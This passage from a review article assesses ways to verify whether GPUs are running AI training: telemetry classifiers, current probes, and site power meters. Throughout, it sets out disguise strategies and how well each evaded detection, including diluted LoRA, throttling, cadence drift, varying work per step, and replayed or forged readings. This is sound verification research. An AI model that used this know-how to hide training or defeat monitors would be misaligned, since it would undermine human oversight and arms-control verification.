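| 1 | Changing how busy the GPU looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
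| 3 | Mixing training into inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined disguises on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Disguises across several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | White-box disguises | Not tested | 43–87% |

A classifier trained only on honest jobs is easy to fool, but training it on some disguises makes it much better at detecting others. Rahman and Tajdari report an average detection rate of 95.2% for unseen disguises, or 92.2% when white-box disguises, which are designed with inside knowledge, are included. These averages weight every family of disguise equally. The lowest rates matter more, because an operator with something to hide would not choose a disguise at random. The most successful disguise designed without inside knowledge kept the GPU's activity low, and the classifier caught it 59.1% of the time. The most successful white-box disguise hid LoRA fine-tuning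 inside a large amount of inference and was caught 42.6% of the time. Both rates are based on little data, with one version of the low-activity disguise and three of the LoRA one.

LoRA is hard to detect because it changes so few parameters, and mixing it with inference leaves very little trace of training in the readings. The mixing also slows training, as Gargiulo and Kulp note after testing the same class of disguise. Rahman and Tajdari argue that diluting a run with inference or idle time makes no economic sense at the scale of the largest models. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much performance their white-box attacker gave up, so their results show how often the disguises worked but not how much training they allowed.

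Rahman and Tajdari describe the white-box round as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. The operator may not need to steal it, because the researchers have published their classifier and invite others to defeat it. That is a good way to find weaknesses, but a verifier would have to use a different version and keep it secret. Before the researchers added examples from the white-box round, the classifier missed some white-box disguises 94% of the time.

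The order of moves in this contest also favours the defender. At the end of each round, the researchers rebuilt the classifier on labelled examples of the latest disguises, and the perfect scores come from the rebuilt classifier. A real verifier wouldn't have labelled examples of what an operator is secretly doing. The white-box attacker also had only one turn and never got to study the classifier rebuilt after it. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that more white-box rounds are needed to learn whether the classifier keeps improving or an attacker with inside knowledge can always beat it.

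### Training on several GPUs

The study's most encouraging results are for jobs running on several GPUs. The classifier detected all four kinds of multi-GPU disguise at least 99.6% of the time without having been trained on them, and even a classifier trained on no disguises detected at least 72%. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the communication between GPUs, which gives an operator one more thing to disguise.

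The paper's more specific explanation is that the classifier learned to recognize traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs in the same server. But NVLink traffic isn't among the nine readings, and the paper mentions it elsewhere as something a fuller monitoring system could add. The classifier can only have picked up side effects of the traffic, such as changes in power or in how busy the GPUs were. This doesn't affect the detection rates, but they aren't a test of network monitoring.

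The largest of these experiments used eight GPUs in one server, while the largest training runs use many thousands across many servers. Rahman and Tajdari expect bigger runs to remain easy to recognize because they need even more communication. This is probably right for an operator who hides nothing, since Vercellino and colleagues found that power swings became more pronounced as they added servers. It is less certain for an operator who disguises training. An operator with thousands of GPUs would also have better engineers than this study's attacker, who worked only within PyTorch, a standard toolkit for AI software, and never rewrote the low-level programs that run on the chip.

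### More detailed readings cost more

GPUs can report far more than the nine readings. Profilers, which programmers use to find out why their code is slow, count the operations and memory accesses of each small program that the GPU runs. Wave, a system that Xu and colleagues published in 2026, uses 24 of these counters. According to Rahman and Tajdari, Wave identifies types of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy but makes jobs take 13 to 54 times as long. That is too slow for continuous monitoring but might be tolerable in an occasional spot check.

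The two accuracy figures are not comparable, because Wave does not detect training. Its public code, sept-usc's *Wave*, checks whether a model is the size its operator claims. A customer could use this to check that a cloud company isn't quietly serving a smaller, cheaper model. The tests give the method claimed sizes 25% below and 25% above the model's true size and record whether it accepts or rejects each one.

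### Forged and replayed readings

These results all assume that the readings are genuine. That is reasonable for one of the two kinds of adversary Rahman and Tajdari consider, the cloud customer, who controls its own programs but not the server's operating system. Heim and colleagues had argued that cloud companies could probably use the billing and technical data they already collect to tell whether a customer is training a frontier model, without seeing the customer's code or data. They named evasion as an unsolved problem, which the disguise tests address directly.

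A reliable classifier would also help catch customers who split one large training run between several cloud companies to stay under a reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist (2025) argue that regulators can detect this, but only if each company can tell what its GPUs are doing. This approach relies on the cloud company being somewhat independent of its customer. Heim and colleagues point out that some leading AI companies run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with one large provider. In those cases, it is less clear why a regulator should trust a company's readings of its own chips.

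The other adversary owns the hardware and controls all the software on it. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, explain that such an owner can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters, and that even high-end chips like the H100 have no built-in way to keep a sealed log. If the owner replays readings recorded during a permitted job, a better classifier would not help, because it would correctly identify the recorded job.

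### Protecting the readings

Rahman and Tajdari answer the objection by listing what the hardware would have to provide. The monitoring software must get its readings from a source that the operator can't alter. The chip must then sign them with a key built into the hardware, so that nobody can swap in readings from another job on the way to the verifier. Each signed message would include a fresh number from the verifier, so that old recordings can't be replayed. The server must also prove at start-up that it is running the verifier's software and not a copy that labels everything as inference. Gargiulo and Kulp also want research to focus on protected readings of this kind.

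Past attempts to protect software from a machine's owner are not reassuring. The usual method is a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a sealed-off part of a processor that the rest of the machine should not be able to read or change. Monfared and colleagues list a series of successful attacks on Intel's and AMD's versions, and say that researchers have also broken NVIDIA's at low cost. NVIDIA's protection is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. That may suit a cloud customer who worries about other customers, but an operator who owns the building can open the server. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) also finds it unclear whether the security assumptions behind TEEs are acceptable for monitoring AI.

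### Checking the readings at the wall

A verifier could also compare the GPU's readings with a meter that the operator's software can't reach. Rahman and Tajdari tried a basic version of this with a smart plug on a desktop computer containing one RTX 5080. They ran 49 workloads, 36 of them disguised training, and collected 13,571 pairs of readings from the plug and the GPU. For the undisguised workloads, the two were related by

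wall power ≈ 0.97 × GPU power + 76 watts.

When the GPU's reported power draw rose by 100 watts, the power measured at the plug rose by about 97 watts. Individual readings scattered around this trend by about 38 watts.

The plug also revealed some of the disguised training. In ordinary AI and scientific jobs, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than the GPU reported. For four families of disguise, the difference was 180 to 230 watts, because hiding the training kept the computer's main processor busy. The GPU's sensors don't measure that processor, so only a meter outside the chip could detect the extra work.

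The check is less convincing as a defence against forgery. Rahman and Tajdari did not forge any readings, so they did not measure how often the comparison would catch a forger. The comparison also covers only one of the nine readings, and mainly its level, which the forest that separates training from inference does not use. In a data centre, a meter on a server or rack would measure several GPUs together with their processors and fans, so a false reading from one GPU would be harder to spot.

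Even untampered readings have an uncertain margin of error. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's documentation gives a 5% accuracy figure for the power readings of Fermi and Kepler, two chip generations from the early 2010s, but none for the A100's energy counter. This uncertainty matters little to a classifier that learns from the same sensors it will later read, but it matters more to a verifier who must decide whether a gap between two meters comes from measurement error or tampering.

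### Measuring the chip without trusting it

Monfared and colleagues don't use the counters and assume that the operator may have tampered with both the server and the GPU. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer comes late.

In one kind of puzzle, the GPU searches for an input whose hash, a scrambled number calculated from that input, falls below a target. If each try succeeds with probability p, the GPU needs 1/p tries on average, and it can finish sooner on average only by trying faster. Solving times vary widely by chance, so the verifier averages them over many rounds and objects if the average exceeds a limit. In another kind, the GPU multiplies large matrices, which occupies the same circuits that AI models use. A third kind consists of calculations that must happen one after another, so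 the operator can't speed them up by splitting the work.

The test that uses the least power checks memory instead of speed, and it runs only occasionally, whereas the other puzzles keep the GPU working. The verifier stores a large block of random data in the GPU's memory and, at unpredictable moments, requests a calculation that needs data from all over the block. If the operator has moved the block elsewhere to make room for another job, the data must come back over a slower link, which adds about S / B seconds, where S is the size of the block and B is the speed of the link. A 32-gigabyte block and a link that carries 64 gigabytes a second would give a delay of half a second.

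Monfared and colleagues timed the hash puzzle on an NVIDIA T4, an older and smaller data-centre chip, while a language model ran on the same GPU. A small model delayed the answers somewhat, and a larger one that took up about nine gigabytes delayed them more, so hidden work does affect the puzzles. But serving a model occupies a GPU just as training does. Although Rahman and Tajdari cite the method as a way to detect training, its stated aim is only to show how heavily the chip is in use. The method could expose an operator who claims that a set of chips is idle, but it gives the verifier little help with one who claims that they are serving customers.

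The method also can't tell two GPUs of the same model apart, so one could respond in place of another. Monfared and colleagues accept this limitation for the situations they have in mind, but it is a serious weakness against an operator with thousands of identical chips.

Kimpson and Gargiulo and Kulp use a current probe instead of the chip's own sensors. They lose the other eight signals, but the operator's software can't alter the probe's readings.

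## Classifying jobs with a current probe on one GPU

Engineers used stray physical signals for monitoring before anyone proposed them for AI agreements. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2019) used electromagnetic emissions to detect when a small embedded computer was running something unexpected. Xiao and colleagues (2023) detected secret cryptocurrency mining from a GPU's magnetic field. Others have used such signals in attacks to steal details of AI models. Gargiulo and Kulp (September 2026) tested whether the current in one power cable is enough to tell training from inference, first on undisguised jobs and then on disguised ones.

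### From the cable to the classifier

Gargiulo and Kulp used an H200 NVL, a version of the H200 GPU on a card that plugs into a server slot and has a separate power cable. Their probe was a Rogowski coil. When the current in the cable changes, it induces a voltage in the coil, and the probe's electronics convert that voltage into a signal proportional to the current. A steady current induces no voltage, so the probe can't show how much the GPU draws on average. Their probe responds to fluctuations between 34 hertz (cycles a second) and 30 million hertz.

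An oscilloscope recorded the signal for five seconds at a time. In a trial at 100 million readings a second, nearly everything of interest lay below one million hertz, so the researchers used ten million a second. Kimpson, who later used the same type of probe, notes that it measures current, not power, because nothing records the voltage, and that it misses the current the card draws through its slot. Both gaps probably matter little to a detector that relies on the signal's pattern.

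Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 recordings of honest jobs. Of these, 680 came from seventeen families of openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, in which the GPU adds up the gradients from several small batches before each update. The researchers recorded each job ten times, reloading the model each time. The other 250 recordings were of 25 workloads that did not involve AI models. Most were single operations such as sorting, copying memory or generating random numbers, and one was an idle GPU.

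The software then calculates 30 features from each recording, and 22 of them describe how the signal's fluctuation divides between high and low frequencies. Fourteen of these split the range from 20 hertz to 8 million hertz into bands and give the share of the fluctuation in each. The other eight features describe the *envelope*, the strength of the signal over successive two-millisecond slices, which shows when the GPU was busy and when it was quiet. One of them measures what fraction of the recording was quiet, and another measures how strongly the envelope repeats itself. None of the 30 features depends on the absolute size of the current. As in Rahman and Tajdari's design, the features go to two random forests in sequence.

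### What the 97% measures

The forests sorted 97% of the recordings correctly into training, inference and non-AI work. Gargiulo and Kulp always tested them on model families that were missing from the examples they learned from. Each model also used the same batch size and text length for training and inference, so the forests could not use those to distinguish the two.

More than half of the recordings, 510 of 930, were training. A detector that called everything training would therefore have scored 54.8%. The researchers also report a measure that is harder to inflate in this way, the macro-averaged F1 score. For each of the three classes, they calculate

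F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of recordings with a given label that deserve it, and recall is the share of recordings deserving the label that get it. They then average the three scores, so the small classes count as much as the large one. The forests scored 0.955 out of 1. The detector that calls everything training would score about 0.24, because it gets zero for two of the three classes.

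The F1 score is slightly lower than the accuracy, which suggests that the forests did worse on the smaller classes. Inference was the smallest class, with 170 recordings, and mistakes on it become false alarms.

Kimpson repeated the experiment on an H200 NVL from the same hosting company. The method scored 0.933 on 300 new recordings that followed the published design. It scored 0.891, with an accuracy of 90.8%, on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings, which Kimpson reduced to 200,000 readings a second and described with 25 features. The lower sampling rate doesn't explain the shortfall, because Gargiulo and Kulp reached 0.930 at an even lower rate. Some of the gap may come from differences in the features and filtering. Kimpson reproduced the basic result, but a verifier who rebuilds the detector from its description should expect to score a few points lower.

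### Why fewer readings are enough

Gargiulo and Kulp also thinned out their recordings in steps until one reading in 256 was left. Accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%, and the F1 score from 0.955 to 0.928. Accuracy was lower still, 92.1%, at the second-lowest sampling rate, so differences of two or three points are probably due to chance.

At the lowest rate, about 38,000 readings a second, a recording can capture frequencies only up to about 19,000 hertz. The detector loses little because almost all of the signal is below that limit. Frequencies above 20,000 hertz account for about 0.4% of the fluctuation in the forward pass, the backward pass and inference, and for 1.5% in the optimizer update. Kimpson found much the same in training recordings, with 99.3% of the variance below 20,000 hertz. The phases of training differ most clearly from one another, and from inference, below 200 hertz.

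A verifier could therefore use much cheaper recording equipment and store far less data. But the lowest rate tested, 38,000 readings a second, is still several thousand times faster than a site meter, so the test gives no reason to think the same features would work on a meter at the edge of a building.

### Four classes of disguise

In the second half of the study, the operator controls everything that runs on the GPU but can't touch the probe. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four classes of disguise on all seventeen models and made 680 more recordings. The first class changes how the GPU carries out the optimizer update. The second, throttling, slows the job down. The third, dilution, mixes training with inference, and the fourth does the same but uses LoRA instead of full fine-tuning.

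They tested three versions of the detector. They trained the first only on honest recordings. They trained the second on honest recordings and three of the four disguises, then tested it on the fourth. They trained the third on all four disguises and tested it on models that were not in its training data.

| Job | Detection, built from honest jobs only | Detection, disguise unfamiliar | Detection, model unfamiliar |
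|---|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Changed optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Dilution | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an extra rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated by resampling the seventeen model families. The 48–88% for diluted LoRA means that the average detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere in that span, not that the detector caught 48% on the worst model and 88% on the best. The span is wide because seventeen families are a small sample.

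Even the detector trained without disguised examples recognized training in every recording where the operator had changed the optimizer update, the phase that makes training stand out most. The rest of the training step, or whatever was left of the update, must have been distinctive enough to identify it.

Diluted LoRA was also the hardest disguise for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to detect. Gargiulo and Kulp conclude from comparing the two results that the probe's faster readings make such disguises substantially harder to carry out, even with a five-second window. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Rahman and Tajdari's attacker could study the classifier first, while Gargiulo and Kulp fixed their four disguises in advance. They describe their tests as initial insights, not a full evaluation.

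Operators may normally know how the detector works. *Whitebox Evasion Is the Baseline for GPU Workload Verification* (2026), a forum post, argues that two states that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting the detector, so the operator would get a copy under the agreement. The post proposes publishing the algorithm and keeping only the timing of the measurements secret. No published test of the current probe has involved an operator with that much knowledge.

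### What the disguises cost

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the slowdown as the drop in real training text processed per second, compared with undisguised full fine-tuning of the same model. Across the four models they list, the drop ranged from 28.1% to 69.3%, so the operator needs 1.4 to 3.3 times as much GPU time for the same amount of training.

The most effective disguise usually also slowed training the most. Diluted LoRA reduced training speed by 62% to 69% on three of the models, but by only 34% on the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The drop would be larger if measured against undisguised LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, because LoRA normally runs much faster. LoRA also gives the operator less flexibility because it restricts which parameters can change.

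In another respect, the figures overstate the penalty, because they treat the inference in a diluted job as entirely wasted. An operator with paying customers would have to run inference anyway, and might hide training in the capacity those customers leave unused. The forum post adds that the penalty deters people who want to make money, but not someone preparing a catastrophe, who can pay and wait.

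### The dip left by the optimizer update

During the optimizer update, the GPU spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory. The current fluctuates less than in the passes before and after, and the remaining fluctuation shifts towards low frequencies. The probe records this as a brief, deep dip in the signal. The dip still occurs in diluted LoRA, but it takes up so little of the recording that it barely affects features calculated over the whole five seconds.

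Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that searches for the dip directly. It measures

depth = 1 − (lowest strength of the signal) / (typical strength of the signal)

where the lowest strength is an average over 20 thousandths of a second and the typical strength is the median of the whole recording. If the signal normally has a strength of 10 and drops briefly to 3, the depth is 0.7. The forward and backward passes are fairly flat and give values near zero, while diluted LoRA recordings typically reach about 0.68. An idle or throttled GPU also produces dips, but in those the signal consists mostly of high-frequency noise. So the rule adds a second condition, that more than half of the fluctuation inside the dip lies below 10,000 hertz. When the forests call a recording inference and both conditions hold, the rule changes the label to training.

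With the rule, the detector caught 98–100% of diluted LoRA even when it had no examples of that disguise. But the researchers designed the rule after seeing how diluted LoRA got past the forests, so this is not quite a test on an unfamiliar disguise. They did not try any disguise designed to evade the rule.

The researchers first set the rule's threshold to the lowest value that produced no false alarms on their inference and non-AI recordings. When they instead chose the threshold on some of the recordings and counted false alarms on the rest, the rule added 0.6 percentage points to the false-alarm rate of the detector built from honest jobs, 1.4 points in the test on unfamiliar models, and 2.5 points in the test on an unfamiliar disguise, which comes closest to a real inspection. A day contains 17,280 five-second windows, so 2.5 points would mean about 430 extra false flags a day for each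 GPU. Waiting for repeated flags would reduce that number but might miss the brief, isolated updates that the rule is meant to find.

### Inference without decode

Every inference recording in the study was a prefill-style forward pass over a block of text, with no decode, the stage in which a model writes its answer. Prefill is easy to mistake for training, which made one part of the test harder. But decode may affect power differently, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes, so the 97% doesn't measure how well the detector would classify ordinary serving.

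Kimpson's tests partly fill this gap. Using Gargiulo and Kulp's recipe and recordings, Kimpson trained one forest detector on the honest jobs and another on both the honest and disguised jobs, then ran both on new recordings of a small language model. Neither detector flagged any decode as training, but the one trained with the disguised jobs flagged 100% of prefill windows as training, and the one trained only on honest jobs flagged 2.4%.

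A likely reason for the false alarms is that the disguised examples contain a lot of inference labeled "training", so the forests learn that a recording that mostly resembles inference may be training. The detector trained without disguised examples avoided those false alarms, but it completely missed one hidden run in which training and serving shared the GPU. The other detector caught that run every time. Kimpson concludes that a verifier could not tell from either set of examples which result to expect.

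These tests have weaknesses too, because the prefill came from a single run of one model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than any in the original study, and Kimpson's copy of the method was less accurate than the original. Even so, they show that a high detection rate on disguised training means little until someone measures how the same detector classifies varied, honest serving.

### One card and a floor at 34 hertz

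All of Gargiulo and Kulp's and Kimpson's recordings come from one kind of GPU working alone, so they don't include the wait for other GPUs that occurs at each step of a large run. That wait would probably make training easier to detect if the forests had the right examples to learn from, but it would also add periods of low power draw that these forests have never processed. The dip rule can distinguish an optimizer update from an idle GPU, but nobody has checked whether it can distinguish an update from a GPU waiting for others.

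The researchers also made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update. For three of the larger models, they reduced the number of small batches in each gradient accumulation cycle so that a whole cycle fit into five seconds. Cycles in real training runs can take longer, and in the slowest jobs that Choukse and colleagues describe, most five-second windows would contain no update.

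Even on a GPU inside a large run, this probe would miss the most visible part of the signal, the large once-a-second swing in power that Kimpson and colleagues look for, because that rhythm is far below the probe's lower limit of 34 hertz. The probe could pick up the rhythm only indirectly. If the fast fluctuations weaken once a second, their envelope falls once a second too, and one of the 30 features estimates how often the envelope repeats. But a five-second recording would hold only a few cycles.

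The low-frequency limit comes from the probe the researchers chose, not from the method. Batronix's *Micsig RCP12000*, a dealer's specification page, lists probes in the same series that respond down to 2 hertz, which is still slightly above the frequency of the rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues track. Other kinds of sensors can also measure steady current. A verifier with access to the cable could clamp on one of each type and record both the slow swing and the fast pattern.

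### Learning the permitted work instead

The trouble with prefill comes from training a classifier on one set of jobs and using it on others. Kimpson tested a different approach, in which the operator declares what each GPU will do and the detector learns only that work. The verifier records the GPU while it serves customers or sits idle, and later flags anything that doesn't match those recordings, so the detector needs no examples of training, disguised or not.

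The detector is an isolation forest, which splits the recorded windows at random on their features until each one stands alone. Each window's score is based on the number of splits this takes, and unusual windows take fewer. Kimpson set the threshold on separate recordings of declared work so that 5% of those windows scored above it.

In 23.4 hours of recordings, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training under each of five classes of disguise. Kimpson also ran it continuously over a day in which training started and stopped during declared serving. It caught all 188 episodes, typically three seconds after training began, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But less than half an hour of that work was decode and the rest was idle time, so the test could by chance have missed a rate of up to about six false alarms an hour during decode. Kimpson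 also left out diluted LoRA, the disguise that had defeated the earlier detectors most often.

Honest work also varies, which can cause false alarms. In a rough check, a detector whose reference came from a few minutes of decode on one day flagged 29% of decode from other days, so a verifier has to record over several sessions. The verifier also has to record every kind of declared work. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference, the detector flagged all prefill, though a verifier would at least notice this error. Real serving includes many models under changing demand, and nobody has measured how large the reference would have to be.

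An operator can do more damage by running training while the verifier makes the reference recordings. The detector may then accept hidden training without raising alarms on declared work, so the verifier sees no sign of a problem. Kimpson compares this to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is proving that the template is genuine. The verifier has to control the recording sessions and test the detector on known training jobs. Some of these should be well disguised, because a spoiled detector can miss disguised training while still flagging undisguised training.

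An alarm from Kimpson's detector means only that the GPU did something the operator had not declared. The detector also flagged heavy computing unrelated to AI, and a run that went through all the steps of training but threw away every update. Under an agreement that requires operators to declare all their work, such an alarm would give inspectors grounds to ask what the GPU was doing.

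## Finding a training run with a power meter on the whole site

A site meter needs a single point of access, whereas measuring each GPU at a site with ten thousand of them would take ten thousand current probes, each inside a server that the operator maintains. An inspector can clamp a sensor around the cable that feeds a hall or building and seal it, without touching the servers. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that inspectors could add such meters to existing data centres.

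However, a whole-site recording is much harder to read because it includes fans, pumps and unrelated jobs. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026) report in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* that servers account for 60% to 90% of a data centre's electricity. Power supplies between the chips and the meter also smooth out the fast pattern that Gargiulo and Kulp relied on, and a site meter is too slow to record it anyway. The slow swing of a synchronous run is still visible. Krajacic and colleagues, who were studying the stability of the power grid, put it at tens of megawatts, repeating between 0.05 and 1 times a second. One of the traces they reproduce falls from full load to half and back every second. They expect smaller swings from inference because fewer servers work in step.

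A meter also records total energy, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a companion paper by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, found this a weak check for hidden work. A site that draws far more energy than its declared work requires must be doing something else, but the energy required per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. For A100 chips, the worst case left room for hidden work equal to 116% of what the machines could have done in the whole period using the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a less demanding format. That worst case assumes that every unknown favours the operator at once, but a schedule the team constructed to match the expected energy still hid 41%. The team's training detector therefore uses only changes in power, not the amount drawn.

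### The simulated site

Kimpson and colleagues simulated two versions of a site. In the training case, a single large run accounts for 90% of the peak power of the site's AI work. Four small training runs share another 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs share the last 5%. In the innocent case, declared inference replaces the large run and the small jobs stay. The detector has to decide which of the two sites produced a recording. The small jobs have faint rhythms in both cases, so the detector has to find a strong rhythm to identify the large run.

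The training jobs follow Ko and Zhu's two-level power curve, with drift added to the large run's cadence. The cadence strays from its average and returns over roughly fifty steps, and the researchers varied the drift's standard deviation from zero to 1.5 hertz. Studies they cite found that degraded hardware can cut a run's speed by tens of percent, which is a drift of a few tenths of a hertz for a run with one step a second. The largest values are therefore a stress test that goes beyond ordinary operation.

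Each recording lasts five minutes at 20 readings a second, with a random measurement error of about 0.5%. The researchers simulated 200 recordings of each kind and set the alarm threshold so that no more than two of the 200 innocent ones crossed it, a false-alarm rate of 1%. With 288 five-minute windows in a day, a verifier would see about three false alarms a day for the whole site. But the threshold depends on only two recordings out of 200, so the true rate could easily be two or three times higher.

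### Following a rhythm that moves

The detector comes from passive sonar and from searches for gravitational waves, where researchers also look for a faint tone whose pitch slowly changes. It first subtracts the average power to remove any constant load, then cuts the recording into 16-second frames. Each frame overlaps the next by half, so a five-minute recording gives 36 frames.

For each frame, the detector calculates a spectrum, which shows how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 of a hertz apart, which gives 23 frequencies in the range the detector searches, 0.3 to 1.7 hertz. Longer frames would separate frequencies more finely, but there would be fewer of them to show how the signal changes over time.

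The detector then compares the strength S at each frequency with the median strength in the same frame:

L = ln(S / median of S)

A frequency with ten times the median strength gets a contrast L of 2.3, one at the median gets zero, and weaker ones get negative values. If the whole site becomes busier or noisier, all the strengths in the frame rise by the same factor and the contrasts stay the same.

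In the last step, the detector looks for a path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. It gives the recording the score of the best path:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L − λ × Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

The first sum adds up the contrast at every point on the path, so a path that stays on a strong rhythm scores highly. In the second sum, k_j is the position of the chosen frequency in frame j, counted in steps of 1/16 hertz, so the sum is the total number of steps the path moves. The constant λ, which the researchers set to 1, is the penalty for each step. The detector takes the highest value any path can reach (the "max") and divides by N, the number of frames, to make recordings of different lengths comparable.

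The penalty for moving lets the detector distinguish a drifting rhythm from chance. Suppose a training rhythm has a contrast of 2.3 and moves up by one step. Following it subtracts 1 from the path's score once and adds 2.3 in every later frame, so the best path follows. If a random spike with a contrast of 3 appears five steps away for a single frame, a detour there and back subtracts 10 and adds only 3, so the best path ignores it. The penalty can also make the detector miss real movement. In one of the simulated training runs, the rhythm shifted briefly and the path did not follow, because the penalty would have exceeded the added contrast.

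With 23 choices in each of 36 frames, there are about 10^49 possible paths. The detector uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the exact best path in a few thousand calculations. It works through the frames in order and keeps, for each of the 23 frequencies, only the best path that ends there, because a worse path to the same point can never become the better one.

Every recording has a best path, even one of pure inference, because the search can always connect some random bright spots. An example inference recording scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91. A score above the threshold means that the site's power draw has a strong, slowly changing rhythm, which periodic loads other than training can also produce.

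### Why a fixed frequency is not enough

A simpler detector calculates the average spectrum of the whole recording and looks for one sharp peak. Kimpson and colleagues also tested this, with the same false-alarm rate of 1%. It found 98% of the training runs when the cadence didn't drift, 59% with a drift of 0.1 hertz, and 23% with a drift of 0.4 hertz. The path-tracking detector found every run at drifts up to 0.4 hertz, 99% at 0.8 hertz, and 96% at 1.5 hertz.

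The simple test fails because drift spreads the rhythm's energy over many frequencies. The test divides the frequency range into slices about 0.02 hertz wide, and a steady rhythm puts most of its energy into a few of them. If the cadence drifts by 0.1 hertz in either direction, the energy spreads over about ten slices and none stands out. A second standard test checks for a wave that stays in phase for the full five minutes. It never detected more than 3% of the runs, even without drift, because ordinary variation in step length already makes the rhythm too irregular.

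The researchers also calculated how well an ideal detector could do if it knew the average spectrum of both kinds of site in advance. It identified every training run at every level of drift, so the tracker could improve by at most four points. This also shows that the two simulated sites are easy to tell apart, but it is not known whether real sites differ as clearly.

### What the meter has to record

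Most meters report an average over a short period, and averaging weakens any rhythm that is fast compared with that period. For a rhythm of frequency f and an averaging period of τ seconds, the share of the swing that remains is

share = |sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

With a one-second average and one step a second, fτ is 1, the sine of π is zero, and nothing remains, as in the logs of the 100-megawatt site. With a half-second average, fτ is 0.5 and the share is 1 / (π/2), or about 64%. The formula gives these values across Ko and Zhu's range:

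| Cadence | Half-second average keeps | One-second average keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 steps a second | 90% | 64% |
| 1 step a second | 64% | 0% |
| 1.5 steps a second | 30% | 21% |

In the simulation, the tracker still found 94% of the runs with a half-second average but only 32% with a one-second average.

The meter must also take readings often enough. Kimpson and colleagues found that two a second was enough, but that detection fell to 33% at one a second. The usual minimum is two readings per cycle, or 3.4 a second to cover everything up to 1.7 hertz. Two a second is enough because a rhythm too fast for the meter appears in the readings at a lower frequency. For example, a cadence of 1.3 hertz then looks like one of 0.7 hertz, which the detector still finds because it is inside the searched range. Many measuring instruments filter out such false frequencies, but the simulated meter did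 not. A verifier whose meter has such a filter should plan for at least 3.4 readings a second, and a typical site meter takes about ten.

The meter's speed matters much more than its precision. In the searched frequency range, fluctuations in the simulated serving load had about ten thousand times the spectral power of the meter's own noise. A fairly ordinary meter would therefore do, as long as the equipment between it and the chips lets the training run's rhythm through. When the researchers simulated wiring that suppressed at least 90% of the swing at frequencies around 1 to 1.2 hertz, detection fell to between 45% and 63%. Energy storage large enough to flatten the load completely would defeat the method, but they did not simulate it.

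A bigger limitation is the range of cadences the detector searches. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), another study of the power grid, considers training steps of one to ten seconds, or 0.1 to 1 hertz. Steps longer than about 3.3 seconds fall below the detector's lower limit of 0.3 hertz, and the swings that Choukse and colleagues and Krajacic and colleagues describe can be slower still. Kimpson and colleagues treat such runs as out of scope, and point out that an operator who slows the cadence on purpose has to process more examples per update, which eventually makes learning less efficient. But some large runs may have long steps for ordinary reasons.

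The verifier could search for lower frequencies by using longer frames. A 16-second frame holds about five cycles at 0.3 hertz, but five cycles at 0.1 hertz take about 50 seconds. A five-minute recording would give only about eleven frames of that length, so the verifier would also need longer recordings.

Slow runs may also be detectable at higher frequencies. Power that jumps between two levels also fluctuates at multiples of its basic frequency, called overtones, and Krajacic and colleagues give a formula for their strength. A run that takes five seconds per step and spends 70% of each step computing has a basic frequency of 0.2 hertz. Its first overtone, at 0.4 hertz, is about 59% as strong and falls inside the searched range. Nobody has tested whether the detector would pick up this overtone.

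### Eight classes of disguise

Kimpson and colleagues then assumed the operator knew everything about the detector, its threshold and the meter, but could not tamper with the meter. The operator could reshape the large run in eight ways, one at a time and at various strengths. The table gives the largest share of five-minute windows that each class of disguise hid, again at a 1% false-alarm rate.

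| Class of disguise | Most windows hidden from fixed-frequency tests | Most windows hidden from the tracker | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random idle time between steps | 88% | 24% | 159% more running time |
| Deliberate drift of the cadence | 71% | 3% | 356% more running time |
| Extreme variation in work per step, first form | 88% | 55% | No extra running time, but 267% more computing to learn as much |
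| Extreme variation in work per step, second form | Not reported | 73% | 93% more computing to learn as much |
| Five others: irregular step boundaries, a different cadence within the searched range, softer power transitions, shallower dips, dilution with other jobs | Nothing to a large share | 0% | Not measured, or only as an upper limit |

The tracker caught at least 95% of windows in 43 of the 46 combinations of disguise and strength. Adding idle time, which lengthens the run, hid at most a quarter of the windows. A version with even more idle time, which increased running time by 375%, hid only 12%.

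Varying the work per step is the exception because the GPUs never stop working. Each update still uses real training examples, so the operator processes as much text per hour as before. The cost appears in how much the model learns from that text. The researchers use a simple model of learning in which one update makes a share

B / (B + B₀)

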